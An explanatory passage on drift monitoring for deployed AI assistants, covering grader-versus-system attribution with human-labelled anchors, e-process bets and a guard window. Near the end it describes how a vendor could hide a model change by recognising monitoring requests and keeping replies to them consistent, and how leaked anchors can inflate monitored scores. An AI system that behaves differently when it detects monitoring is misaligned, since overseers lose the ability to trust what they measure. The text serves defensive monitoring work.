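Suppose the assistant always states 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. The grader wrongly fails 5% of the right answers and wrongly passes 20% of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, so the grader's errors cancel out. After an update, a stricter grader fails 15% of the right answers and passes 10% of the wrong ones. Measured accuracy falls to 0.70, and the mean Brier excess rises from 0 to 0.06. The new ovens had the same effect, but here the assistant is still right 80% of the time.

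Sending old questions to the assistant and grading the new replies would not settle the matter, because either the assistant or the grader could be responsible for a lower score. To test the grader alone, the operator has to store both the question and the answer and have the grader score that pair again. The two replays together give these patterns, provided that the change affects the stored items:

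| What changed | Stored prompts sent to the assistant | Stored answers sent to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Same probabilities | Same grades |
| Assistant's model | Different probabilities | Same grades |
| Grader | Same probabilities | Different grades |
| Correct answers | Same probabilities | Same grades, unless someone updates the grader |

Neither replay distinguishes new traffic from new correct answers, so the operator still needs records of question types and reliable grades for that.

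### Human-labelled anchors and the guard window

*Who Drifted*, which measured the false alarms of rolling z-tests, also gives a method for telling a changed grader from a changed system. In its experiments, a cheap language model scores every item, and a stronger model, the grader, scores about 30% of them. A main group of e-processes tests whether scores have fallen on any criterion, such as correctness, within any topic.

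A second group of e-processes watches the grader. It uses 200 anchors, which are stored answers that people scored before monitoring began. After every fifth item, the grader scores one anchor chosen at random. If its score is y and the human score is h, both between 0 and 1, the software calculates

g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

If the grader gives 0.5 to an answer that people scored 0.75, g is 0.375. The baseline, g₀, is the average of g over all the anchors at the start, so a grader that has always been stricter than people does not cause an alarm. Each criterion has two bets. One multiplies its capital by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) and gains if the grader becomes stricter, while the other multiplies its capital by 1 − λ(g₀ − g) and gains if the grader becomes more lenient. Five criteria give ten bets, so keeping the total false alarm rate at 10% requires a threshold of 100.

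A stricter grader also lowers the scores in the main monitor, so both alarms may go off, and the main alarm may go off first. The guard-window rule therefore attributes the change to the grader if the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm or within W items after it, and to the system otherwise. A longer window delays attribution to the system, but the chance of wrongly attributing a change to an unchanged grader stays below 10%, because the guarantee for the anchor alarm holds however long the monitoring runs.

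The study simulated streams of 1,200 items from recorded scores of assistant replies and, in a second dataset, of summaries, with a change at item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. The anchor alarm detected this in 60 of 60 streams of assistant replies, with a median delay of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. All of these streams simulate the same version change. The rule never attributed the change to the system, but that error was unlikely here because the new grader was more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores.

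A harder test used the same grader with a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. The next table shows how often the rule attributed the change to the grader.

| Guard window | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The paper reports the last result as 240 of 240, but its detailed figures list only 120 runs. The stricter prompt lowered summary scores more than reply scores, so the anchor alarm went off sooner.

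In half of these runs the system had also become worse, and the study still counts "grader" as the correct verdict. That verdict means the main alarm is unreliable until the operator has established a new baseline for the grader. It doesn't rule out that the assistant has become worse too.

The method also needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors, one replayed after every 20 items, and a window of 50, the rule misclassified an artificial change in the grader as a change in the system in 48 of 60 streams. With the full set, it never made this error. Grading more of the traffic makes the main alarms faster, so the operator also has to replay anchors more often to keep up. The full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong grader score everything. It combines the anchors from all topics, so it is less able to detect a change in the grader that affects only one topic.

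A "system" verdict can reflect a worse assistant or harder questions, because the study defines system drift as any change in the new items or in their true quality. The main monitor sets a separate standard for each topic, so a new mix of topics need not cause an alarm, but harder questions within a topic can. After a "system" verdict, the firm would still have to replay stored prompts to check the assistant's model and reweight its earlier errors to check the traffic.

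### Stale and leaked anchors

An anchor becomes stale when its human label is no longer correct. For example, people may have marked a reply promising a 30-day return period as correct before the firm shortened the period to 14 days. If someone then gives the grader the new policy, it will rightly fail the reply, and the disagreement with the label will count as evidence that the grader has changed, even though the change is an improvement. If nobody updates the grader, it will keep passing the outdated reply, in agreement with the outdated label, and no alarm will go off.

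*Who Drifted* recommends periodically relabelling the anchors against the current standard. The operator then has to calculate a new baseline and restart the bets. With four restarts a year, raising the threshold from 100 to 400 would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

Chauvin and colleagues point out that a vendor could hide a model change by recognising monitoring requests and keeping its replies to them consistent, or by storing the old log-probabilities and returning those. They think the risk of discovery would discourage this, and that storing replies to every possible prompt would take too much memory.

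Leaks can also happen without intent to deceive. An operator who sends the same anchors every day leaves many copies in the vendor's logs, and a later model may have trained on them. Its scores on the anchors could then improve while its answers to new questions stay the same or get worse. As a precaution, the operator can hold back some anchors and use them only after an alarm. If scores have changed on the daily anchors but not on the reserved ones, a leak is a likely explanation. Border inputs are easier to replace, since finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints, but the operator has to search for them while the model is still in its normal state.
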